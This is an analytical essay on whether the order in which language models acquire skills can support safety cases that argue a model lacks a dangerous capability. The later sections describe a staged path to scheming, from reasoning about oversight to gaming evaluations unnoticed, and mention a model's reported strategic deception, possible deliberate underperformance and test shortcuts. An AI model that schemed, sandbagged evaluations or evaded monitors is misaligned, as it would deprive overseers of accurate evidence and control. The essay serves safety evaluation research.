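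Researchers disagree about whether RL can combine skills that a model has learned separately. *Primitives and Paths* describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which RL did so. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems only if its earlier supervised training had included chains of two. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where models often scored above 69 per cent on each of two skills after RL but rarely solved problems that needed both.

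In *Primitives and Paths*, three models had learned the operations F and G but could not combine them. RL raised Gemma's accuracy to 48 per cent and left the two Qwen models at zero. RL may need an occasional success to reward, and before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 combined training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Successes this rare are easy to miss in testing, so a score of zero on a test set is weak evidence that RL will fail.

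RL seems less able to supply a component that the model lacks entirely. Models taught only F still solved nothing after RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RL failed to extend reasoning to new contexts when pretraining had included almost no examples of them, but succeeded when such examples made up more than about 1 per cent of the pretraining data.

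Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied questions that combine a memorised fact with one given in the prompt. After supervised training on these composite questions, a model scored 90 per cent on familiar chains of relationships, such as the occupation of somebody's business partner, but 18 per cent on chains with a relationship it had not practised, and RL barely improved it. A model trained on the two component skills separately started at 35 per cent on familiar chains, but RL improved it greatly, including on unfamiliar relationships.

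The study tests what a model should practise before RL if it is to handle unfamiliar cases. It assumes by definition that the composite skill requires the components, so despite the title, it is not evidence for that requirement. The model trained directly on composite questions reached 90 per cent on familiar ones without practising the components separately.

Training on a composite task can also teach its parts. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on mixed sequences of insertions and deletions improved two models at both the sequences and the single steps, while RL on single steps brought little or no improvement on the sequences. The structure of a composite task also affects when models learn it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which a model must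 reach a target number by combining given numbers. During RL, models mastered expressions that split evenly into smaller ones before they mastered long, lopsided ones.

### Skills that work alone but not together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows that success at individual skills can be a poor guide to success at combining them. Researchers taught skills to language models by learning soft prompts, short blocks of numbers added to the input while the model's weights stay fixed. One soft prompt made the model shift a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another made it swap neighbouring digits, turning 66473782 into 66747328. Each skill generally worked well alone.

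When the researchers supplied two blocks at once and asked for the final result, average accuracy was no more than 7.6 per cent in any of the seven models. When they ran the model twice and passed the first answer to the second skill, accuracy was 88 to 100 per cent. A low score in a single call is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot do a task, since a user or an automated agent can often split the task.

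Training one skill alongside another improved accuracy on combinations, but mostly with the particular block used in training. In two Qwen models, median accuracy on combinations reached 98.0 and 95.3 per cent. Replacing the partner block with another that performed the same operation with at least 90 per cent accuracy on its own lowered the medians to 12.7 and 0.5 per cent. Two models that pass the same test of a skill may therefore differ in whether they can combine it with other skills.

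Skills learned in pretraining may combine more easily than those added by fine-tuning. The new digit skills worked well with previously learned operations that had appeared alongside them during fine-tuning.

### Training on the harder task alone

Fine-tuning can test a supposed prerequisite more directly than the order in which skills appear under prompting. For the plural pair, a researcher would choose checkpoints that cannot yet form plurals, fine-tune each on pairs such as *child* and *CHILDREN*, and test it on new nouns. She would also test the plain plural at intervals during fine-tuning. These tests would show whether a model can learn the capitalised plural (B) while the plain plural (A) stays below its threshold.

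| B after training on B alone | A | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Below threshold | The precursor claim is false for these tests. The prerequisite claim is also false if the model really lacks A |
| Learned | Above threshold | A may be necessary or a by-product. The checkpoint's initial failure at A did not prevent it from acquiring B |
| Not learned | Below threshold | A may be the missing part, or the training may have been too short or the checkpoint too weak |
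| Not learned | Above threshold | A is not enough for B. Whether it is necessary remains open |

If the model learns B while its score on A stays low, A may only be hidden, for instance by a new habit of answering in capitals, so the researcher must check that it is absent. Fine-tuning can also erase other skills. In Sun and Dredze's experiments, training on classification tasks cut performance on text generation by an average of 61 per cent. To help reveal a hidden skill, the researcher could train both the fine-tuned model and the original checkpoint on a few examples of plain plurals and compare the results, as in the counting example.

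A model might also reach B without using A. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that this was rare in mathematics problems where the answer to one part feeds into the next. Only 0.43 per cent of the solutions examined reached the correct final answer with a wrong intermediate value. This figure appears to be a share of all solutions, including failed ones, so the share among correct solutions would be higher.

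The second outcome, in which the model learns both skills, is a problem for a safety case even though it seems to support the prerequisite claim. The developer would have cited the checkpoint's failure at A as evidence that it could not do B, but an attacker could have trained it on B without considering A. The failure is useful evidence only if the model still cannot do B after such training.

When neither skill is learned, the researcher should teach A to another copy of the checkpoint and then repeat the training on B. *Primitives and Paths* makes such a comparison. After training on 300 examples of combined problems, the three models that had practised G separately solved 75, 96 and 19 per cent of new ones per attempt. Versions without that practice solved at most 0.5 per cent. RL then raised their scores to between 17 and 40 per cent, so models could still learn the combination without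 practising G separately, though it was much harder.

These versions also come closest to the first outcome, since they had seen G only inside combined problems and failed almost every question about G alone. But those G scores come from before RL, so they don't show whether G was still below threshold once the models had improved at the combined problems. Even if the scores had stayed near zero, they would have refuted only a precursor claim based on questions about G alone, because the models did carry out G in their successful solutions.

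No one appears to have published a run of the full test on successive pretraining checkpoints, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle for small models, since Sun and Dredze's entire study took about 1,100 GPU hours, or a little over three weeks on their two processors. A researcher could apply the same method to composite tasks with known parts, provided she tested the parts as well as the task she trained the model on.

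## From one model's history to comparisons between finished models

An inability argument usually concerns a finished model, so it is natural to test it on other finished models. These differ in size, design and training data, which are the same for all checkpoints of a single run. If two skills keep the same order across many finished models, that order is less likely to be a peculiarity of one run.

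*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) allows a direct comparison because it gave the same school mathematics problems to checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and to finished models from eight developers. The problems cover 44 skills, called standards, from the Common Core, a curriculum that 41 US states use. Each standard belongs to a school grade, here from kindergarten to eighth grade. A program generated problems in symbols and GPT-4 put them into words, which produced 4,900 problems, or about 110 per standard. The paper's text mentions 23 finished models, but its results list 22, all from 2024 or earlier.

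### The order within Pythia

After 28,000 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia was best at a kindergarten standard, adding and subtracting within 5. By 57,000 steps, its accuracy on this standard was 37 per cent, and it also did relatively well on two first-grade standards, both involving short word problems with numbers up to 20. About halfway through training, it began to manage a sixth-grade standard, calculating powers such as squares and cubes.

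Pythia learned powers, a sixth-grade skill, better than several skills that schools teach years earlier. Mishra and colleagues show learning curves only for the seven standards on which the last checkpoint scored at least 30 per cent, one of which is powers. Their problem set includes at least twelve standards from kindergarten to second grade, so at least six of those were still below 30 per cent when training ended. Apart from the powers, the order of the seven curves looks like the order in which schools teach, but it leaves out these early standards.

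The scores are also too low to give emergence times in the usual sense, since Pythia was still far below 80 per cent on every standard at 57,000 steps. Early checkpoints often repeated the question instead of answering it, so some of the improvement came from learning to answer at all. This could affect the order, because a short expression may be easier to respond to than a story about pirates.

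The researchers later tested checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo. According to Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), many skills appeared in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, with simple arithmetic before algebra, even though the training text was jumbled. The post doesn't include a measure of the correlation's strength. Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence of prerequisites, because schools also tend to start with simple, common skills.

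### The order across finished models

The finished models also did best on the early grades, but their scores did not fall steadily across the later grades. The table gives the average accuracy that Mishra and colleagues report for each grade, followed by the average of the 22 models they list. The two averages differ by up to six points, perhaps because the reported ones include models missing from the list.

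| Grade | K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported average (%) | 87 | 91 | 89 | 87 | 70 | 59 | 78 | 57 | 38 |
| Average of the 22 listed models (%) | 92 | 95 | 93 | 88 | 68 | 56 | 78 | 55 | 44 |

All 22 models scored higher on sixth-grade problems than on fifth-grade ones. The gap ranged from 7 points for GPT-4o to 32 for two versions of Meta's CodeLlama. Fractions are a likely reason, because the fifth-grade standards that Mishra and colleagues discuss involve adding, subtracting or multiplying them, while the sixth-grade ones involve powers and decimals. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 94 per cent on the sixth-grade problems but 34 per cent on fifth-grade word problems that required adding or subtracting fractions.

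The training data may matter too. DeepSeek Coder 33B ranked 15th overall but third on powers, and Llemma 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, ranked 18th overall but fifth on powers. Powers are common in code and mathematical text, and Pythia's training data also contained code. Perhaps Pythia learned powers early simply because its data contained so many of them.

In both the history of one model and the comparison between models, simple arithmetic comes first, and at least one sixth-grade skill comes earlier than its grade would suggest. There is too little evidence for a closer comparison. A researcher could rank Pythia's seven standards by emergence time and by the number of finished models that pass each one, then correlate the two rankings. But with only seven standards, Spearman's correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be clearly better than chance.

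Even a high correlation would not establish whether any particular skill is a precursor of another, and the same is true of the rankings of composites and their parts.

### The two-by-two test

To test a precursor claim about finished models, a researcher can sort them by whether they pass the easy task and whether they pass the hard one. Suppose she tests 100 models and gets these results.

| | Passes the hard task | Fails the hard task |
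|---|---|---|
| Passes the easy task | 45 | 40 |
| Fails the easy task | 0 | 15 |

Only a model that passes the hard task but fails the easy one (the lower left cell) can refute the claim. If the researcher already knows which models pass the hard task, she needs to give the easy one only to those 45, because either result from the other models would be consistent with the claim.

The school results, for example, contradict the claim that any model that fails fifth-grade mathematics also fails sixth-grade mathematics, as the curriculum's order would suggest. With a pass mark of 70 per cent, 14 of the 22 models pass the sixth-grade problems, and 7 of those 14 fail the fifth-grade ones. The claim is also false with other pass marks.

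| Pass mark | Models that pass grade 6 | Of these, models that fail grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 | 10 |
| 60% | 20 | 10 |
| 70% | 14 | 7 |
| 80% | 11 | 7 |
| 90% | 7 | 7 |

Some of these counterexamples are marginal. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B both scored 69 per cent on the grade 5 problems, so a few more correct answers would have brought them up to the 70 per cent threshold and removed them from the count. But four other models scored at least 77 per cent on grade 6 and no more than 60 per cent on grade 5, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

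These models are counterexamples to the claim that each grade's skills depend on those of the grade before. They don't refute the narrower claim that a skill depends on its apparent component skills, because working out a cube doesn't require adding fractions. To test the narrower claim, a researcher would need two standards where one seems to contain the other. For example, adding fractions with different denominators involves multiplying whole numbers.

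The opposite claim, that any model that fails sixth-grade mathematics also fails fifth-grade mathematics, has no counterexamples at any pass mark. This is probably because the fifth-grade problems are harder for language models, since it would be odd if children's work on fractions required powers and decimals. A developer might still use this regularity as a precursor claim about similar models, but it gives no reason to expect the same pattern in a model trained heavily on fractions.

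### How much an empty cell shows

As with repeated training runs, an empty lower left cell only limits how common exceptions can be. If a share p of all models that pass the hard task fail the easy one, the chance of seeing no exceptions among n independent passing models is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

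p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 45 models, p is 6.4 per cent. (The shortcut 3/n gives 6.7 per cent, or nearly 7.)

A safety case needs a different rate, however, because the developer wants to know how likely a model that fails the easy task is to pass the hard one. Only 15 models in the example failed the easy task, and none of them passed the hard one, so the corresponding limit is 18 per cent. Even this may be too low, because those 15 could be small, old models that would have failed the hard task even if they had been able to do the easy one. The best comparison for a strong new model with one unexpected weakness would be with models that fail the easy task but are about as capable in other respects, and there may be very few of these.

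Both limits also assume that the models are independent, which is rarely true. One developer may reuse the same training text for several models, and others may fine-tune those models and release them under new names. If the 45 passing models amount to only five independent cases, the limit rises from 6.4 to 45 per cent. A fairly small correlation between models is enough for this. Survey statisticians estimate the effective size of a clustered sample as

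n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between two members of the sample. With n = 45 and r = 0.18, the result is five. The formula is only a rough guide here, and the researcher cannot estimate r from a table with no exceptions. She could instead count each pretraining run, or each developer, as one case and see how much the limit changes.

The checkpoints of a single run are even less independent. A Pythia run has 154, but if the easy skill emerges before the hard one and neither is lost, all the later checkpoints repeat the same result. For this purpose, the run is closer to one case than to 154.

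Shared ancestry does not weaken a counterexample in the same way. If five versions of one model all pass the hard task and fail the easy one, counting them as five cases may exaggerate how common the exception is, but they still disprove a claim about every model. The seven models that passed grade 6 and failed grade 5 at the 70 per cent mark came from five developers, so they do not all reflect one company's training data.

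It would be better to group fine-tuned variants by their original model and report how many groups contain an exception than to leave the variants out. Leaving them out would make the sample more independent, but it would also remove some of the models most likely to be exceptions, because fine-tuning can damage unrelated skills.

The researcher must also choose the two tasks before looking at the scores. The 44 standards form 946 pairs, and each pair can be ordered in two ways. With only 22 models, some pairs will have an empty cell by chance, and a developer who searched for them could present one as a well-supported precursor claim.

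### Strong models that fail easier tasks

Models with similar overall scores can have very different skills. Google's Gemma 7B and Microsoft's phi-2 scored 62 and 63 per cent on the whole set of problems. On a fourth-grade standard about calculating with large whole numbers, Gemma scored 94 per cent and phi-2 scored 22. On another fourth-grade standard, comparing two fractions, phi-2 scored 90 per cent and Gemma 19. (Mishra and colleagues describe the first standard as multiplication in one place and as addition and subtraction in another.)

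Gemma can handle large numbers but fails to compare fractions, and phi-2 does the reverse. Taken at face value, these results rule out the claim that either skill is a precursor to the other. The models' overall scores don't reveal this difference, just as similar average accuracy at equal perplexity did not show that Xia and colleagues' models had the same skills.

Gemma's score of 19 per cent may not reflect a lack of skill. If the task was to classify the first fraction as larger than, smaller than or equal to the second, guessing would give about 33 per cent. A score well below that would suggest a systematic mistake or answers in the wrong form. A few examples of the required format might have raised the score sharply, but each model in the study was given only one worked example, from a different set of problems.

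GPT-4o is a clearer case. It ranked first overall in the study but 22nd on solving pairs of equations with two unknowns, while Gemma 2B, which was last overall, ranked 11th. Mishra and colleagues found that GPT-4o relied too much on decimal approximations when working with fractions, which led to wrong answers. It may well have known how to solve the equations. Its failure could make it look like an exception to a precursor claim in a two-by-two table, although asking it to keep exact fractions might be enough to remove the exception.

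A model can also rank low on a skill it performs well, because a few wrong answers can lower its rank by many places when nearly every model scores close to the maximum. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked third overall but 19th on a kindergarten standard, finding the number that makes 10 when added to another. It still averaged 95 per cent across the four kindergarten standards.

Errors in the test set also matter more when scores are high. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4 translate each word problem back into symbols, and discarded the problem if its answer had changed. In a sample they checked by hand, 97.7 per cent of the remaining problems matched their intended answers. A model that answered every problem correctly as written would therefore be marked wrong on about 2 per cent of them. GPT-4o scored 98 per cent on each of the first four grades, so it may have made hardly any real mistakes there.

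For the same reason, finding one hard problem that a model solves and one easy problem that it misses shows very little. Suppose a model solves 95 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, and that its errors are independent. If a researcher picks one problem of each kind at random, the model has a 3 per cent chance of solving the hard one and missing the easy one. With 100 problems of each kind, she could find about 300 such pairs among the 10,000 possible, even though the model is clearly better at the easy problems. Testing whether one skill is a precursor to another therefore requires enough problems to measure each skill.

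Accuracy on separate problems can also make a skill look more reliable than it is. When a model answered a problem correctly, Mishra and colleagues asked follow-up questions that each changed one of the numbers or added information. They counted the model as successful only if it got the original problem and its follow-ups right.

| Model and skill | Original problem | With follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
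| GPT-4o, adding and subtracting fractions | 90% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, multiplying and dividing within 100 | 100% | 73% |
| phi-2, multiplying and dividing fractions | 57% | 8% |
| Gemma 2B, adding and subtracting within 1,000 | 93% | 26% |

Some decline is inevitable because the model has more chances to make a mistake. If GPT-4o had a 90 per cent chance of answering each of three questions correctly, it would get all three right about 73 per cent of the time, so the extra chances for error account for more than half of its drop. They explain none of Haiku's drop, because Haiku made no mistakes on the original problems. phi-2 often did not use its own correct answer. When asked to multiply that answer by a third fraction, it started again, wrote out the product of all three numerators and denominators, and tried to evaluate these in one step.

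If the test of the easy skill included the follow-ups, more models would fail it, which would probably produce more exceptions to any precursor claim that starts from that skill. A more forgiving test would produce fewer exceptions, but it would be useful less often because fewer models would fail it. Either way, the developer has to give the new model exactly the same test as the models in the comparison, because a claim that holds for isolated sums may not hold for a model that fails only when the sums are part of a conversation.

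Sometimes a task is easier only from a human point of view. In written addition, people start with the units and carry to the left, so adding the units correctly looks like a prerequisite for getting the higher digits right. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained on addition consistently learned the leftmost digit first, then the rest from left to right. When they learned to multiply a long number by a single digit, they also learned the digits from left to right, except for the units digit, which they learned quickly in parallel.

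Partway through the addition training, such a model gets the leading digit right and the units digit wrong. This contradicts a precursor claim based on the method that schools teach, which starts with the units digit. The model may be estimating the size of the answer, which is often enough to get the leading digit. The models in that study were trained only on arithmetic, so a language model also trained on worked solutions might learn the digits in another order. But the result shows that a developer cannot derive a precursor claim just by listing the steps a person would take.

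### Factor analysis and causal direction

Leaderboards hold scores for far more models than the school study covers, and researchers analyze these scores with factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many tests by a few underlying factors. If models that do well on one mathematics test usually do well on three others, for example, a single factor might account for all four scores. The factors might be interpreted as capabilities, some of which depend on others.

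*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies exploratory factor analysis to scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the data to determine which tests belong to each factor. The thesis sometimes describes capabilities as causing benchmark scores, but it acknowledges that its model is purely observational. It recommends confirmatory analysis, in which researchers specify the factors in advance, and experiments that alter the circuits linked to a capability.

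Correlations cannot reveal a precursor because they are the same in both directions. Suppose that 40 of 100 models pass both an easy and a hard task, 30 pass only the easy one, and 30 pass neither. No model is an exception to the claim that the easy task is a precursor to the hard one, and the correlation between the two results is 0.53. Now suppose the 30 models that passed only the easy task had instead passed only the hard one. The correlation is still 0.53, but 30 of the 70 models that pass the hard task are now exceptions. Any method that uses only the correlations would treat these two cases alike.

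Larger models trained on more text tend to be better at most skills, so two skills can be highly correlated across a leaderboard even if neither helps with the other. Comparing models of similar size and training would remove part of this effect but leave fewer models to compare.

Researchers can sometimes learn more from comparing three or more skills than from comparing two. If skill A affects skill C only through skill B, then among models with the same level of B, knowing A should not help predict C. But the same pattern appears if C affects A only through B, or if B affects both A and C. Benchmarks also measure each skill imperfectly, so models with the same score on B will differ somewhat in their real ability at B. A may therefore still help predict C even if it affects C only through B.

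Missing results cause another problem. The leaderboard changed its set of benchmarks between its first and second versions, so a model may have scores for one set but not the other. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates underlying abilities from both versions, assumes that, given those abilities, whether a score is missing does not depend on the score itself. It acknowledges that there could still be bias if this assumption is wrong. The two-by-two test has to leave out any model with only one of the two scores. If developers are less likely to publish results for a strong model that does embarrassingly badly on an easy benchmark, the omitted models will include some of the exceptions.

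A researcher can partly avoid these problems by running both tests herself on every model she can obtain. But to learn which skill depends on the other, she has to change one of them. She could train several finished models further on skill A, train copies of them on unrelated material for the same number of steps, and see whether skill B improves more in the first group. Then she could repeat the experiment, training on B and measuring A. If training on A improves B but training on B leaves A unchanged, A evidently helps with B, though it may not be necessary for it.

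## What an inability argument can take from learning order

Learning order is useful to a safety case only if it helps the developer estimate how much a model's failure on a proxy task lowers the chance that the model can do the dangerous task.

### The case for using it

A precursor claim is about models that fail the easier task. Few finished frontier models fail easy tasks, but a training run can leave hundreds of checkpoints, many too weak for tasks that are trivial for the finished model. The developer can test these checkpoints for only the cost of running them. They also resemble the developer's current model more closely than a competitor's model does. Balesni and colleagues argue that forecasts from a series of models require the models to differ only in size and in the computing power used, and checkpoints from one run come close to meeting this condition.

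A single training run can test many supposed prerequisites, so a developer can use it to check how reliably experts identify them. Experts often decide what a dangerous task requires by thinking through its steps. A developer could ask the same experts to list the prerequisites of a hundred harmless tasks, record their answers before a training run, and then count the inversions, where the model learned a task before its supposed prerequisite. If the experts were wrong about a fifth of the harmless tasks, nobody should rely on their judgement alone for cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues already accept similar evidence for the adequacy of a proxy task, namely tests of how well someone can forecast a model's results under untried conditions.

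The evidence also comes early. If a supposed prerequisite turns out not to be one, the developer learns this from models too weak to do harm and has time to find a better proxy.

Learning order can also show when a proxy is too hard. Goemans and colleagues point out that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks on which the system does badly. A very hard proxy makes almost any model look safe. But if models learn the proxy late in training, after tasks that are supposed to require it, then failing it is weak evidence of inability.

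### The case against it

The most serious problem is that the dangerous task has no emergence time if no checkpoint can do it, so the checkpoints can't show whether the proxy comes first. All the evidence has to come from other pairs of tasks, and the developer has to argue that the proxy and the dangerous task resemble those pairs. So far the pairs studied are very simple, like the ones in Liu, Sun and colleagues' study, whose largest model has 13 billion parameters.

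A developer could study harmless tasks that are more like the dangerous one, such as breaking into a practice network. But once a model can do a close imitation of the dangerous task, that success is better evidence of whether it can do the dangerous task than the order in which it learned the parts.

Frontier systems also acquire many skills after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can teach a model the parts of a task by having it practice the whole task. Tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, act and correct itself over many steps) can supply skills the model never learned. A model that is bad at arithmetic can write a script to do it, and one that lacks a fact can look it up. The order in which pretraining checkpoints acquire skills may therefore differ from the order in which an attacker could obtain them.

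Developers could answer this objection by also testing checkpoints from reinforcement learning, with the same tools and scaffolding that users will have. This would be a large improvement, but the result would apply only to that combination of training, tools and scaffolding. If developers change the scaffolding for their next product, the order might change too.

These objections count against using learning order to support a precursor claim, but they have much less force when the order refutes one. A developer who responds to an inversion in a small model by restricting the claim to large models must explain why size matters. Learning order is therefore more useful for ruling out proxies than for establishing them.

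### How far a failed proxy lowers the estimate

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model has the dangerous capability. Suppose also that a model without the capability has a 70 per cent chance of failing the proxy. (The other 30 per cent can do the proxy but not the dangerous task.) Let q be the share of capable models that fail the proxy. After a failure, the chance that the model is capable is

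0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8 × 0.7).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such models, 200 are capable and 800 are not, and 560 of the 800 fail the proxy. If q is 29 per cent, 58 of the capable models also fail, so 58 of the 618 models that fail are capable, or about 9 per cent. If q is 4 per cent, 8 of the 568 models that fail are capable, or 1.4 per cent.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on q, which is hard to measure. In the previous section's example, none of the 45 capable models was an exception. If the models are independent, q could be as high as 6.4 per cent, and a failure leaves at most a 2.2 per cent chance of danger. If they amount to only five independent cases, q could be 45 per cent, and a failure might lower the chance of danger only from 20 per cent to 14.

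Getting below 1 per cent in this example would require q to be under 2.8 per cent. Establishing this at 95 per cent confidence would take about 105 independent capable models with no exceptions. Such a sample can't exist for a capability that no model should have, so the developer has to use an estimate of q from harmless tasks.

Poor elicitation also raises q. Suppose only 4 per cent of capable models really lack the easier skill, but the test misses the skill in a tenth of the models that have it. Then 13.6 per cent of capable models fail the test, and the chance of danger after a failure rises from 1.4 to 4.6 per cent. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) made it one of its main claims that its model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but added that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of them.

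The published inversion rate of 29 per cent is not an estimate of q, because it is a share of task comparisons and q is a share of capable models. An inversion misleads a tester only if the model she tests lies between the two emergence times, when it can do the harder task but not yet the easier one.

Model B, from the invented example used earlier to explain inversions, shows the difference. It learned to write capitalised plurals at 30 billion tokens and to capitalise at 40 billion, so the pair is inverted. But a tester who used capitalising as the proxy would be misled only at the 30-billion-token checkpoint, one of the four that can write capitalised plurals. Before that checkpoint the model could do neither task, and after it the model could do both.

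If 29 per cent of pairs are inverted, and the gap in each inverted pair covers about a seventh of the checkpoints that can do the harder task, then q is roughly 4 per cent for a randomly chosen capable checkpoint. The same inversion rate could therefore be consistent with either of the estimates above.

A developer relies most on an inability argument when a model may have only just become dangerous, so the figure for when the harder task emerges is more relevant than the figure for a random checkpoint. When the harder task emerges, the model still can't do the easier one in 29 per cent of pairs, which is the full inversion rate. That share falls as the model learns more of the easier skills, but if it never learns the easier skill in a pair, that pair stays inverted.

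None of these numbers is precise enough to settle whether a system is safe. Balesni and colleagues expect current estimates of this sort to be badly calibrated. Goemans and colleagues avoid a numerical risk threshold because it would imply more rigour than is currently possible, but they suggest that attaching probabilities to the individual claims in a safety case could make it more accurate. The calculation is similarly useful because it shows which assumption the conclusion depends on.

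### Proposals for precursory capabilities

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that developers break every high-impact capability down into precursory capabilities. It defines these as simpler "but for" skills without which a certain action is impossible, and arranges them in zones that lead up to a red line. Developers would report each precursory capability to a government AI safety institute as soon as they detected it, before releasing the model.

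Their example is scheming, which begins with skills such as reasoning about oneself and about being affected by others. The next skills are reasoning about oversight and the need to undermine it, then pursuing goals covertly, and finally gaming evaluations without being noticed. They argue that a system can't reason about the need to undermine others' oversight unless it can first reason that others can affect it.

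This order comes from analysis rather than measurement, and Pistillo and Stix present it only as an illustration. Researchers could test parts of it on training checkpoints. If an early checkpoint lied about its abilities when given a reason to, but could not answer questions about who oversees it, the order would appear to be reversed. But the model might have learned to imitate lies in its training text without reasoning about oversight.

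Pistillo and Stix also use "precursory" for skills that help but aren't required. They compare a dangerous system to a thief who needs locksmithing to rob a vault, but then say that a thief with this skill is more effective than one without it. The second claim is weaker, because a thief without the skill might still succeed by stealing the combination.

The weaker claim, that locksmithing usually comes before burglary, may be enough for an early warning. If it holds, reporting locksmithing when it appears will usually give the authorities time to prepare, and a few exceptions would make the warnings less reliable but still useful. Exceptions do more damage to an inability argument, because a developer who declares a system safe on the grounds that it lacks locksmithing would be wrong in those cases.

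According to Pistillo and Stix, some developers were already breaking down dangerous capabilities in 2024. Anthropic described some tests as simpler precursors of its autonomy threshold, and OpenAI listed problem solving and adapting to shutdown attempts among the components of autonomy. Pistillo and Stix object that the thresholds in such company policies are levels of capability, which need not be causally linked.

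### How Google DeepMind uses precursor tests

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to that harm and defines each level as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause it. A model below every level counts as acceptable to deploy, so the framework has the form of a strict precursor argument.

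Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses this argument. The table lists four sets of tests and what must be assumed for each result to support the argument.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro's result | Google's conclusion | Assumption behind the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness and stealth | Solved 3 of 11 and 1 of 4 | Level not reached | Undermining human control requires these skills, and the tests detect them |
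| Hard cyber challenges, one skill each | Solved 11 of 12 | Alert threshold reached | High scores may mean that the critical level is near |
| Simulated cyberattacks from start to finish | Solved 0 of 13 | Critical level not reached | A model that could help with severe attacks would solve at least some of these |
| Machine-learning research tasks | Well below the alert threshold | Critical levels not reached | A model that could speed up AI research would do better on these tasks |

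The tests of situational awareness and stealth come closest to testing prerequisites. Google argues that a model can do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions only if it has basic situational awareness and is as stealthy as the most skilled humans. In one awareness test, an agent must notice that a setting limits how much it can write at a time, and change that setting to finish its task. In one stealth test, a customer-service agent can work faster by breaking rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations.

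Google's judgment of the risk from Gemini 3 Pro relied heavily on the assumption that these skills are necessary. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances, but Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Balesni and colleagues express the risk from scheming as the product of three probabilities: that a model can scheme, that it will if it can, and that harm follows if it does. If there is some evidence that a model is willing to deceive, a low estimate of risk depends much more on showing that it can't do so effectively.

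The link between these tests and sabotage is plausible but incomplete, because an agent that overlooks a limit in its settings might still plant a flaw in the code it is writing. The result for the rule-breaking agent is more relevant, since sabotage under supervision also requires judging what a monitor will catch. Google describes the approach as exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for which results would make the risk acceptable.

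On one stealth test, Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the Gemini 2.5 models. Balesni and colleagues recommend further investigation when a larger model suddenly scores lower on a dangerous-capability test, because the model may be underperforming deliberately. Poor elicitation or chance could also explain a drop. Whatever the cause, the apparent loss of a skill between generations is weak evidence of what the newer model can't do.

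Google ruled out a second, higher level of stealth and awareness simply because the model had not reached the first. The order follows from the definitions, since a model able to undermine control while people monitor its outputs could presumably also do so when nobody monitors them. This inference needs no evidence from training, but any mistake about the first level carries over to the second. The 2026 framework replaced both levels with a single one for stealth and situational awareness, which is meant to capture significant rather than severe risks. Models that reach it undergo periodic reassessment.

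### When the parts are no longer missing

The cyber results show that Google needed harder tests to support an inability argument as its models improved. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, each of which tests a single skill, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, so Google could hardly argue that the model lacked the individual skills an attack requires. Google relied instead on 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks, in which the agent might have to gather information, exploit a vulnerability, map the network and then exploit another vulnerability.

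This matches the expected order, in which skills emerge before combinations of them. But the new challenges are gated tasks, so a score of zero doesn't show how far the model got or whether a single step blocked it. Google makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds.

The number of attempts strongly affects whether a model solves any challenges. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of an attack's four stages. It will complete the whole attack about once in 123 attempts. With ten independent attempts at each of 13 such challenges, it has a 35 per cent chance of solving none. With 200 attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve some. A safety case should therefore report the number of attempts and the success rate at each stage when the agent starts from that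 stage.

Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 single-skill challenges by an unintended shortcut. Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them as intended and counted both as solved. Counting them was the cautious choice for a test, but the shortcuts show that a model can reach a goal without using the method its testers intended.

### Proxies that cover only part of the work

Google's test of research ability uses five tasks from a benchmark called RE-Bench and allows a total of 32 hours for each. Google reasons that these tasks are only a small part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. But a model could fail at open-ended experiments and still save researchers a lot of time on routine programming. In its 2026 framework, Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models integrated with workflows, not from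 a model alone. It says it may also use information about its own rate of progress, which would show such help directly.

The biology and chemistry tests show a similar gap. Google describes the information in its multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for helping someone to cause harm. But an attack may require this information without requiring the model to know it, since the attacker could get it from a textbook and use the model for something else. Google also used expert red-teaming and early results from a laboratory trial with novices.

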